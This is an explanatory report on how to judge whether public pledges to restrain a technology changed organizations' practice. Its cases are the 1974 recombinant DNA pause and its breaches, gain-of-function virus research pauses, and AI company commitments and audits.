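# What organizations did after publicly pledging to slow or restrict a technology

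## How to tell whether a pledge changed an organization

Scientists, companies and research funders sometimes publicly promise to hold back a technology they are developing themselves. A group of molecular biologists made such a promise in 1974 about some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Google made one in 2018 about AI in weapons, and several AI companies have since made them about AI models above a stated level of danger.

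A restraint pledge is a public promise by an organization or group to pause, slow or limit its own work on a technology, or the technology's sale or use. Some restraint pledges are moratoria, which temporarily halt a defined kind of work, with or without an end date. Others are threshold commitments, in which the pledger promises to take a specified step, such as pausing, once the technology reaches a stated level of danger.

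A pledge is usually easy to find, but it is hard to tell whether it changed anything because outsiders rarely see the budget meetings and project schedules where the important decisions are made. The best evidence is follow-through, meaning changes inside the organization that carry out the pledge and would probably not have happened without it. The hardest part is showing that the changes would probably not have happened anyway.

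### Pledges, laws, treaties and grant conditions

No statute, treaty or grant requires an organization to make a restraint pledge. Courts enforce laws, and states that sign a treaty owe duties to one another. A laboratory that stops an experiment because its grant forbids the work is protecting its income and has promised the public nothing. But the funder may well have made a restraint pledge, if it chose to stop paying for that kind of work and announced the decision.

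A voluntary pledge can later become legally enforceable. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time) to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explained. Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, a large developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect. If a company copies an old voluntary promise into its framework and then keeps it, it may be doing so to avoid the penalty rather than because of the original pledge.

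### Decoupling

Sociologists have studied the gap between official policy and daily work for about fifty years, and much of that research goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Meyer and Rowan argue that society has fairly fixed ideas of what a proper organization includes, such as a personnel department, a research unit, or a safety program. An organization that adopts these things gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve its work. But the official structures often fit the work badly, and close inspection would expose the misfit. Organizations therefore loosen the connection between their stated policy and their daily practice, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

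Meyer and Rowan list signs that an organization's formal policies are decoupled from its actual work. Goals become vague, managers leave the work to professionals, data on results disappear, and inspections become ceremonial. Hospitals, in their example, count treatments and try to ignore cure rates. The arrangement holds because people inside and outside the organization assume that everyone is doing their job, so nobody checks. Meyer and Rowan call this a "logic of confidence and good faith". They do not regard it as fraud, and they note that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things run.

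For a restraint pledge the implication is uncomfortable. The pledger collects approval on the day of the announcement, before anyone has changed anything.

*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) measured how far large US corporations carried out their announced plans to buy back their own shares. It covered six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when investors were pressing managers to show that they served shareholders and many boards responded with such plans. The plans gave a number of shares but no date, so management could buy a small fraction, or none, without contradicting them. Companies carried out less of their plans where the chief executive had more power over the board, and where they shared directors with companies that had neglected their own plans. Westphal and Zajac had earlier studied long-term incentive plans, which boards adopted ostensibly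 to tie executive pay to performance, and found that 54 percent of them never led to the grant of a single share. They had also found that the stock market's favorable reaction to such policies could last even when nothing followed, which is a reason not to treat public approval as evidence that a pledge changed an organization.

Westphal and Zajac could do this because share purchases appear in financial records. Restraint is harder to trace because an experiment that nobody ran leaves no such record.

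An organization can fail to carry out a policy without acting in bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, used 359 interviews to study 17 multinational corporations under identical outside pressures. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap between policy and practice was deliberate in some cases and unplanned in others.

A policy can also fail after people have carried it out. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, 2012) distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) defines symbolic adoption as failing to meaningfully carry out a policy, for lack of will or capacity. In symbolic implementation, the organization carries out the policy routinely, but the policy has little clear connection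 to its main goals. The study found both in interviews about strategic plans with the leaders of 200 nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ninety-three of the nonprofits had a plan or were writing their first, often because a funder required one.

Suppose an AI company promises to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. If it skips the tests, its adoption of the policy is symbolic, and checking the logs would reveal this. If it runs every test but the tests are too weak to find the danger, it will pass any compliance check without making the public safer. Bromley and Powell think this second problem, a gap between means and ends, has become the more common and consequential of the two. They expect it to make organizations' internal structures more complicated, keep them in perpetual reform, and divert resources from their core goals. Later research on corporate responsibility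 has followed them. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues for shifting attention from whether companies carry out their programs to how the programs affect the environment and society.

### Four outcomes

A restraint pledge can end in four ways:

- Practice changed and stayed changed. The organization altered projects, spending, staffing or releases because of the pledge, and the alteration lasted.
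- Practice changed and later reversed. The organization did hold back for a time, then withdrew or loosened the pledge and went back to the work.
- Absorbed. The organization kept to the words, but its decisions, budgets and projects stayed as they would have been anyway.
- Broken. While the pledge still stood, the organization did what it had promised not to do, or failed to take the step it had promised.

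A company has reversed its pledge if it withdraws the pledge before resuming the work, and broken it if it resumes the work first. If it rewrites the pledge before the terms have affected any project, the pledge counts as absorbed, because there was no change to reverse. Parts of a large organization's pledge can also fall into different categories.

All four outcomes concern an organization's practices. Whether a change in those practices reduced any danger needs a separate judgment.

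### The counterfactual problem

Pledges that an organization absorbed without changing much are the hardest to spot, because from outside they look like kept ones. Political scientists ran into the same difficulty with treaties. Several scholars had noticed that states mostly comply with regulatory treaties despite weak enforcement, and inferred that enforcement matters little. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) replied that most such treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. It compares the mistake to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds that orchestras with 75 percent fewer rehearsals make no more errors than others, and decides that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

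Judging compliance with a treaty requires controlling for how demanding the treaty is, just as judging a musician requires controlling for the difficulty of the music. Downs and colleagues measure this by "depth", the extent to which an agreement makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can directly observe what the parties would have done, so Downs and colleagues offer two crude substitutes, either the state of affairs when the parties signed or a projection of the trend up to that point.

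The two substitutes can give opposite answers. For example, a firm might tell investors it will launch a new AI system on March 1. On January 10, its project manager moves the internal date to August 1 because a shipment of chips is late. On February 1, the chief executive announces a pause until August 1 for safety, and the firm launches on that date. The pledge delayed the launch by five months if measured against the public launch date, but not at all if measured against the internal schedule on January 31. The firm kept its pledge exactly, but the pledge was absorbed by a delay the firm had already planned.

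The announcement and the launch date would look the same whether or not the pledge changed the organization, but the January schedule can settle the question if its date is trustworthy. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) classifies this kind of evidence by whether a hypothesis must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

A hoop test is one that a true hypothesis must pass. If the pause was a real delay, the firm must have been able to launch before August. Its chips arrived late, so it could not have, which eliminates the hypothesis. A smoking-gun test confirms a hypothesis that passes but does not rule out one that fails. Evidence that would pass here might be a February order that took available chips and engineers off a project that was on schedule, or a fee the firm paid a customer for late delivery. Collier's weakest category is the straw in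 the wind, such as an employee's remark that the team was disappointed. A doubly decisive test would confirm one explanation and eliminate its rivals, but few single documents can do that.

The executives may already have been discussing a pause in December, in which case the January schedule could itself be an effect of the coming pledge, so the reason the manager wrote beside the new date matters as much as the date. Collier added in 2019 that both explanations can be true. If the chips had arrived on August 1 and the firm had then held the launch until October 1 to finish its safety tests, the late chips would explain five months of the delay, and the other two would count as follow-through on the pledge.

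*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists several records that would help check a pledge, including logs of how a company allocates its computing power, records of decisions, release checklists, and logs of concerns that staff raised with management. The computing logs seem especially useful for checking a pause, because they would show whether the company's chips moved to other work in the week after the announcement or kept running the job it said it had paused.

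### What each kind of evidence can prove

Evidence about a pledge can be ranked by what each kind can prove at its best. From weakest to strongest, the kinds are the pledger's own statements, published documents, staffing and budget figures, leaks and staff testimony, contract and court records, and outside audits. This order is a rough guide, since a dated budget line can easily be worth more than a careless audit.

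An organization's own statement proves that it made a pledge, when it did so, and in what words. The statement is very little help in establishing what happened next, because organizations tend to report success whether or not they kept their promises. But there is good reason to believe a company that admits it missed its own deadline, since it gains nothing by saying so.

Published documents, such as policies and safety reports, are stronger evidence because they contain details that somebody can later check. But they show only that the formal policy changed, and the work may not have changed with it, which is known as decoupling. Documents can also understate what an organization does. Brandtner (2021) compared organizations' survey answers with five million words from their websites and found that many displayed management practices for show, while ratings led some to play down practices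 they did have. Scores based on disclosure are subject to both errors. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) grades companies only on public disclosures, so a company with a low grade may have acted without disclosing it.

Figures on staff and spending are harder to fake, because people and money used for one purpose are unavailable for others. But a firm can relabel existing work by moving twenty engineers into a "safety" department without changing what they do. It can also announce a budget and spend a tenth of it, much as the buyback companies did, or let a team grow while the rest of the firm grows five times as fast. Actual spending over several years, compared with the firm's total spending, is far better evidence than an announced budget.

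Leaks and staff testimony are often the only evidence of why an organization made a decision. An insider can report that managers set the launch date before the safety review began, which a budget would not show. But insiders know only part of the organization, some have grievances or a financial stake, and a leaked memo may be a draft that nobody approved. Silence from staff proves little, because speaking out is risky. California's SB 53 bans retaliation and requires large developers to keep an anonymous reporting channel, according to the National Law Review. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes, so it may not cover an engineer who happens to see that a "paused" project is still running.

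Contracts record dates, prices and permitted uses at the time of the agreement, and the parties had no reason to write them for historians. Court records add testimony under oath and documents that a party had to hand over. But a contract shows only how a customer was allowed to use a technology, which may differ from how the customer used it. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and a settlement can end the case before anyone tests them. Court records also cover only the pledges that led to lawsuits.

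Outside audit ranks highest because an auditor can examine the work itself, but its reliability depends heavily on who pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but the researchers found that 59 percent did. When the researchers changed the auditors' incentives to reward accuracy, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants cut their pollution.

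Depth of access matters as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for AI companies:

| Level | Typical length and access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to one system, a few internal documents | Glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment |
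| Moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

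The level of assurance an audit provides has to match the pledge. Moderate assurance is enough to confirm that a company followed its release procedure for a particular product. Confirming that a company kept a promise not to train a certain kind of model requires high assurance, because audits at lower levels can miss a training run that the company does not mention. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that limited audits were already feasible, at roughly $300,000 to $600,000 each. It estimated that high-assurance audits would be feasible in early 2027 at the earliest, at several million dollars a year.

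Even an honest, accurate audit can mislead if it examines only part of a company. Auditors might confirm that a paused project is inactive while the same work continues in another department under another name.

### Design features to note in every case

Seven features of a pledge's design affect whether anyone can hold the organization to it, but they don't prove that the organization was sincere. Organizations choose their own promises, so a precise promise that was kept may just have been easy to keep.

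- Precise scope: wording that lets an outsider decide whether a given project falls under the pledge. "Dangerous research" fails this test, while a list of named experiments passes it.
- Deadline: a date by which the pledger will act, or until which it will hold off. The share buyback plans lacked one, so nobody could ever call them late.
- Named person responsible: an identified individual or office with the authority to stop the work, who must answer for it if the work goes on.
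- Cost to the pledger: the money, time, staff or market position that it gives up compared with what it would have done anyway. This is what Downs and colleagues mean by depth, and it is the best protection against mistaking an absorbed pledge for a kept one.
- Outside checking: access to the relevant records for somebody whom the pledger does not control. Who selects the checker, who pays, and who can block publication all belong in the description.
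- Penalty: a loss, fixed in advance, that follows a breach. Deeper promises need heavier ones. In an illustrative model by Downs and colleagues, two states begin with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty to cut them by 5 percent holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37 percent.
- Exit clause: wording that lets the pledger drop or loosen the pledge, for example if a rival does not follow it. It matters who decides that the condition has arrived. If the pledger decides alone and need not explain itself, the clause can cancel the other six features.

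## The pause on recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 to 1980

To make recombinant DNA, scientists cut pieces of DNA from different sources and join them. They often put the joined DNA into bacteria, which copy it every time they divide.

The experiments usually used the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some biologists worried about what would happen if an altered strain escaped. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine DNA from a bacterial virus with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Another biologist telephoned to warn him against putting the result into *E. coli*, and Berg shelved that step. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a simple way to splice plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Other laboratories soon asked for plasmids. According to *Doomsday*,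 a 1977 article in Time, some of those scientists were planning the same kind of tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

### The letter of July 1974

Berg chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on the problem, which published a letter in *Science*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment. The first would create plasmids that could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

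The pause left a large area of research open, since scientists had only to weigh their plans carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Four of the eleven signatories (Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness) had already done such work with DNA from toads or fruit flies, which the letter cites, and they could continue. But Boyer and Cohen had also been combining plasmids for antibiotic resistance, and the pause did restrict new combinations of those.

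The pledge was precise enough for outsiders to judge whether most experiments fell within its scope, but it had few other features that help outsiders hold anyone to a promise. Nobody had the authority to stop an experiment, nobody would inspect, and there was no penalty. The pause had no end date and was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". But Berg and colleagues also called for an international meeting early in 1975, which in practice became the deadline. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up a committee to write safety guidelines.

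### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Donald Fredrickson reconstructed the meeting from tapes and interviews in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He had become NIH director in 1975 and overseen the guidelines that followed, so he had a stake in how the events were portrayed.

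He describes a fairly chaotic meeting. One working group proposed an elaborate system of restrictions, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the pause without them. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could face lawsuits and government regulation. The organizers then worked through the night on a statement, and in the morning Sydney Brenner, a British-based biologist, forced a vote on whether work should resume with safeguards. The participants agreed overwhelmingly that "the pause is over". Only four or five people voted against the full statement, but they included Watson and another signatory of the letter, Cohen, who objected that he had not seen the final wording.

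The Asilomar participants kept some of the most dangerous experiments off limits and allowed the rest under safety rules. Within a day of the meeting, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued its full guidelines on June 23, 1976.

### What changed in a working laboratory

The guidelines combined two kinds of protection. Physical containment meant the room and the equipment, at four levels:

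- P1 was an ordinary laboratory with standard good practice.
- P2 added limits on who could enter and more care with procedures that throw droplets into the air.
- P3 required special construction, such as lower air pressure inside so that air flowed in rather than out.
- P4 was a sealed facility with airlocks and showers, like those for the deadliest germs.

Biological containment meant using organisms that would not survive outside the laboratory. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or the plasmid so much that no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the new DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 was a weakened system that had also passed tests in animals. Riskier experiments needed higher levels of physical and biological containment, though for some a laboratory could use a safer organism instead of a more secure room.

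Fredrickson recalls that biologists had previously handled viruses on open tables and moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube plugged with cotton. Now each institution with NIH money needed a local biosafety committee, which had to certify every year that the facilities, procedures and staff training were adequate. The scientist in charge had to report safety problems in writing to that committee and to NIH. Teams also could not use a plasmid until NIH had certified it, and by January 1977 NIH had certified only two for work with mammalian DNA.

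LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH advisory committee, judged that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the field by two or three years at most. He wrote this in the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir, which is sympathetic to both. NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment requirements for many experiments with the standard *E. coli* strain, which scientists used in about 80 percent of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Many scientists using the strain then had to notify only their local committee.

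### How well scientists kept the pause

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for a federal bioethics commission, reports no known violations of the 1974 pause. Nobody visited laboratories or collected their records during its seven months, so the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim in the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* that the pause was "universally observed".

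There is better evidence that the pause stopped some work. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent a 16-page memorandum to the signatories and hundreds of other scientists, promising to stop plasmid experiments he already had under way. The only evidence for this is his own statement, but it was specific, and his colleagues were well placed to notice if he broke his promise. To observe the pause, the scientists who had asked for plasmids to use with tumor viruses also had to drop their plans. Berg had less to give up, since he had shelved his own experiment in 1971. At least part of the pledge was therefore carried out, but nobody counted the experiments that scientists postponed, so it is impossible to say how much.

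### The San Francisco insulin breach

The first known violation came after the pause, when the guidelines were in force. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was racing Harvard and others to clone an insulin gene (isolate it and copy it in bacteria). Cook-Deegan traces what happened and reprints a federal judge's findings from a later patent case between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly.

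In mid-January NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322, an efficient new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory. The rules also required the NIH director to certify it, and the director was waiting for more safety data. Boyer phoned a colleague with the good news, and the colleague phoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich told his department chairman, William Rutter, that he planned to go ahead with the rat insulin gene, and Rutter agreed without checking.

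On February 4 Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting that NIH had not certified the plasmid. The team made no new clones but kept growing and studying the ones it had. On March 1 an NIH official told Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory, that the plasmid was still uncertified. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

Goodman told Rutter within days, and was soon discussing a deal with Eli Lilly and with Genentech, a new biotechnology company. His notes from a March 15 call to Genentech include "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." Around the same time, Rutter called DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of NIH, and later testified that he had handled the call in a way that would convey the facts without creating a need for formal disclosure. They agreed that the laboratory would destroy the clones, and Ullrich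 said he destroyed the bacteria on March 19.

He kept the purified DNA. Rutter and Goodman sent each other identical registered letters that month recording that they had chosen to keep it. But at the trial, both men testified that they had destroyed all of it, and the judge did not believe them.

NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on April 18. Three weeks later Rutter submitted a paper to *Science* reporting that the team had cloned the gene with pMB9, and in May he and Goodman announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the earlier work. That month the chairman of the university's biosafety committee heard a rumor about the earlier work from a technician. He raised it with his committee in June, but the members did not learn enough to realize it was a violation. The NIH office responsible for the guidelines apparently found out only on September 9, when Nicholas Wade,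 a reporter for *Science*, called to ask about it. After his article appeared, scientists began to ask how the team had finished so fast when a Harvard group was taking much longer, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977).

A Senate subcommittee questioned Rutter in November. The hearing put the breach and the late disclosure on the public record but did not establish why they had happened. Rutter told the senators that commercial interests had not motivated the use of pBR322, and that the patent application did not rest on it. NIH and the university investigated and took no further action.

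By 1995, Eli Lilly's lawyers had the laboratory notebooks, the registered letters and Goodman's notes. That year the judge found that the team had knowingly broken the guidelines after February 4, that its published data came from pBR322, and that Rutter had not been candid with the senators. He ruled that this conduct made the patent unenforceable. In 1997 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, overturned that ruling because the choice of plasmid would not have mattered to a patent examiner, though it wrote that pBR322 "appears to have been used".

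The breach endangered nobody. Tests that spring showed pBR322 to be very safe, and NIH certified it in July. But the breach weakens the case that everyone kept the 1974 pause. Although UCSF had a biosafety committee and a written duty to report, NIH heard nothing official for six months. Readers of the published paper could not have detected the problem, because the paper named the wrong plasmid. In 1974 there were no committees and no duty to report, so a similar breach would have been easier to hide.

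### Harvard and UCLA

A second accusation followed within months. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, learned through a freedom of information request that NIH had no formal safety agreement on file for the experiments of Charles Thomas at Harvard Medical School. Thomas had helped to write the guidelines and openly called the dangers imaginary. Harvard and NIH both concluded that his laboratory had followed the rules throughout, and Cook-Deegan describes the affair as a bureaucratic tangle. Thomas still lost access to his recombinant DNA grants for five months during the investigation, a greater loss than the San Francisco team suffered for a real violation.

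NIH punished a deliberate breach in 1980. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, after telling them and the Israeli hospital that he would not. He resigned as department chairman, and NIH ended several of his grants early. His more serious offense was breaking the rules that protect patients, so the penalty is weak evidence of how NIH would have punished a laboratory violation alone.

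### Companies outside NIH's reach

Scientists from Merck, General Electric and the British branch of Searle attended Asilomar, but the guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Private funding also complicated oversight inside universities. In November 1977 Rutter told Fredrickson that nobody had sent NIH a safety agreement for Boyer's work on the hormone somatostatin because Genentech had funded it under a contract.

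Congress considered extending the rules to industry but never did. Instead, companies could register voluntarily by sending their plans to NIH for review, as a university scientist would, and many did. By 1980 the advisory committee was reviewing proposals from Genentech and Eli Lilly and writing safety advice for large-scale production. Members had to decide when to close their meetings to protect trade secrets. The arrangement lasted, and a version of the guidelines printed in the Federal Register (1994) still had a section on voluntary compliance.

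The registrations prove that companies submitted some of their projects, but not that they submitted all of them or followed the approved procedures. A firm that registered three projects and did not disclose a fourth would have appeared fully compliant. Registration may also have been little burden to firms. Walters reports Fredrickson's satisfaction that the committee had helped prevent delays in moving products from the laboratory to the factory. If it did, companies had a commercial reason to register whether or not they had changed anything, and some of this compliance was probably an absorbed pledge.

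### Why scientists complied

People usually explain the good record by noting that the field was small, one agency funded most of it, and the pause was short and had a clear end.

The field's small size helped the pause in 1974, because the signatories included the inventors of the main techniques, and other laboratories depended on them for materials and goodwill. It was less helpful in 1977, when a handful of teams were racing for the same gene and each knew that a few weeks could decide who got the credit and the patent.

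NIH funding is a strong explanation for why scientists complied with the guidelines. Walters points out that they knew a violation could cost them their funding, and Thomas's five months without grants would have reminded them. But NIH had no recombinant DNA rules for its grantees when the pause began. Scientists may have expected rules because Berg and colleagues had publicly asked for them, though that expectation is a much weaker pressure than a grant condition.

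The length of the pause probably mattered more. Scientists were giving up about seven months, and a meeting was already planned where they could argue for resuming. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken the later NIH guidelines more often if the guidelines had been more burdensome or less flexible. The known violations fit his view, since they all happened after open-ended rules replaced the short pause. However, scientists had more than five years in which to break those rules, and that would produce more violations than seven months even if the rules were no harder to follow.

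Scientists probably did not write the 1974 letter to keep legislators away. Members of Congress introduced their bills years later, and the letter did a lot to create the public alarm behind those bills. At Asilomar, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg even opposed the proposed restrictions because he feared they would become law. But fear of outside control did influence the end of the meeting. Fredrickson writes that the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

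By 1977 the explanation fits much better. Congress had two bills before it in March, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, led scientists in lobbying hard against them. Susan Wright's history *Molecular Politics* has a chapter titled "Derailing Legislation", with a section on biomedical research as an "affected industry". Fredrickson told scientists who disliked the NIH committee to consider what Congress had in mind. Cook-Deegan suggests that if news of the San Francisco breach had come out that spring, Congress might have passed a stricter law.

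In 1980 and 1981 some of the organizers of Asilomar supported proposals to abolish the NIH committee and make the remaining guidelines voluntary. By then the evidence suggested that the dangers were small, but the bills in Congress had also died. The organizers may have been following the evidence, or they may have felt they no longer needed the guidelines to head off legislation.

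## The pauses on gain-of-function virus research, 2012 to 2026

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property or strengthens an existing one. The public dispute is about the experiments that could make a germ spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. Their aim is to predict how viruses will evolve and to develop vaccines and other countermeasures, according to *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The risk is that an altered germ could escape from the laboratory or that someone could misuse the published results.

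Publicly announced pauses have stopped some gain-of-function virus research three times since 2012. Influenza researchers paused their own experiments in 2012, much as the molecular biologists had done in 1974. In 2014 and 2025, the US government stopped paying for some experiments. The government made the pledge in both of those cases, since the laboratories were only obeying grant conditions.

### The virologists' pause of 2012

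In late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, were waiting to publish papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The teams had altered it so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among people.

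Epstein (2025) traces the dispute and the resulting rules in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. A government advisory board on the misuse of biology first recommended that the journals omit some details from the two papers, but reversed itself in March 2012, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

Between those two decisions, in January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause. They promised to stop any research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and to do no experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research could continue. The signatories defended their work without conceding that it was unsafe, and said the pause would give people time to find solutions.

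The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. The researchers extended it by almost eight months, and then Fouchier, Kawaoka and Adolfo García-Sastre, a virologist in New York, called for the work to resume because some countries had met the conditions for it. In January 2013 the original signatories and one new signatory declared the pause over. Scientists with US funding had to wait until February 21, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of NIH, issued its funding rules.

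This pledge had a precise scope, and its signatories included the people who had done the experiments. But it provided for no inspections or penalties, so the evidence that the signatories kept it is their own word. It is also hard to say how much work the pause delayed. Both teams had finished the experiments in their papers before it began, so they gave up fairly little in the first 60 days. By December 2012 NIH was discussing a draft of the new rules with influenza researchers, so laboratories that relied on NIH might have had to wait anyway. The pause probably changed practice for a while, and the researchers did not break it, because they ended it openly before going back to work.

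The February 2013 rules outlasted the pause. They required proposals for this kind of H5N1 research to meet seven criteria and to undergo review at HHS, above the agency that wanted to fund them. One criterion was that the altered virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein considers this the most important criterion, because a virus that would never have appeared outside the laboratory poses a risk, and researchers can learn little from it about real outbreaks.

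### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 government laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made people doubt that even the best laboratories could contain a virus capable of causing a pandemic. One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, called for curtailing the creation of such viruses until somebody had measured the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely.

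On October 17 the White House announced a pause in funding for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. SARS and MERS are dangerous respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) reported that the government would fund no new studies of this kind and was asking scientists to halt their current ones voluntarily.

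NIH wrote to the laboratories whose projects it thought the pause covered. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said when the pause ended that the pause had initially stopped 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein stresses the word "urgently", which should have excluded valuable work that could wait for the new policy. MERS was causing outbreaks in the Middle East at the time, which made urgency easier to argue.

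Kawaoka's response shows how a laboratory could comply without shutting down. He told Greenfieldboyce (2014), an NPR reporter, that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about experiments already under way, but he did not say he would stop them. He had publicly defended the research a few months earlier, so he probably complied more because NIH controlled the money than because he had changed his mind.

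The government used the pause to study the problem. The National Academies held two symposia, the contractor Gryphon Scientific delivered a risk-benefit analysis in April 2016, and the advisory board issued recommendations a month later. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and HHS adopted its own framework that December, which ended the pause for HHS after a little over three years. No other department has issued an equivalent framework, so the 2014 pause continued to apply to them.

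The evidence of follow-through is better here than in 2012, because a funder's grant files show when it stopped paying. Laboratories lost money for work they had wanted to do, and eleven projects received no exemption. Only two of the frozen projects went on to the new review in 2018, so if Collins's count is right, nine others did not. Their grants may have expired, the scientists may have dropped the disputed experiments, or the new definition may no longer have covered their work.

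### Four projects in seven years

The 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus. The 2017 framework covered any germ, but its criteria for review were much narrower. A project needed review only if scientists could reasonably expect it to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant an altered germ that was likely to be both highly virulent and highly transmissible among humans, with uncontrollable spread. A project could therefore make a virus considerably more dangerous without needing review if the virus was likely to meet only one of these conditions.

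HHS reviewed four projects under the framework in about seven years. It approved the two frozen projects after requiring changes to reduce their risks. It funded only part of the third, leaving out the work that fell under the definition, and it rejected the fourth in 2024. The reviews clearly had some effect, but they were rare. Epstein writes that the low number surprised people who had helped write the policy.

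The definition explains part of this. The White House guidance also exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development. The advisory board had said such work would not usually need review, but it wanted any such project that met the definition to be reviewed.

The referral procedure was probably just as important. HHS officials reviewed only the proposals that a funding agency sent them, so the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether it needed outside scrutiny. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that HHS had given its agencies no standard for deciding what researchers could "reasonably anticipate". Two officials could disagree about whether to refer the same proposal, and both could defend their answer. The office also criticized how little HHS disclosed about the review process, which made it hard for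 outsiders to judge whether it worked.

The framework may also have led some scientists to avoid the review by not proposing such experiments, but nobody has counted the proposals they decided not to write.

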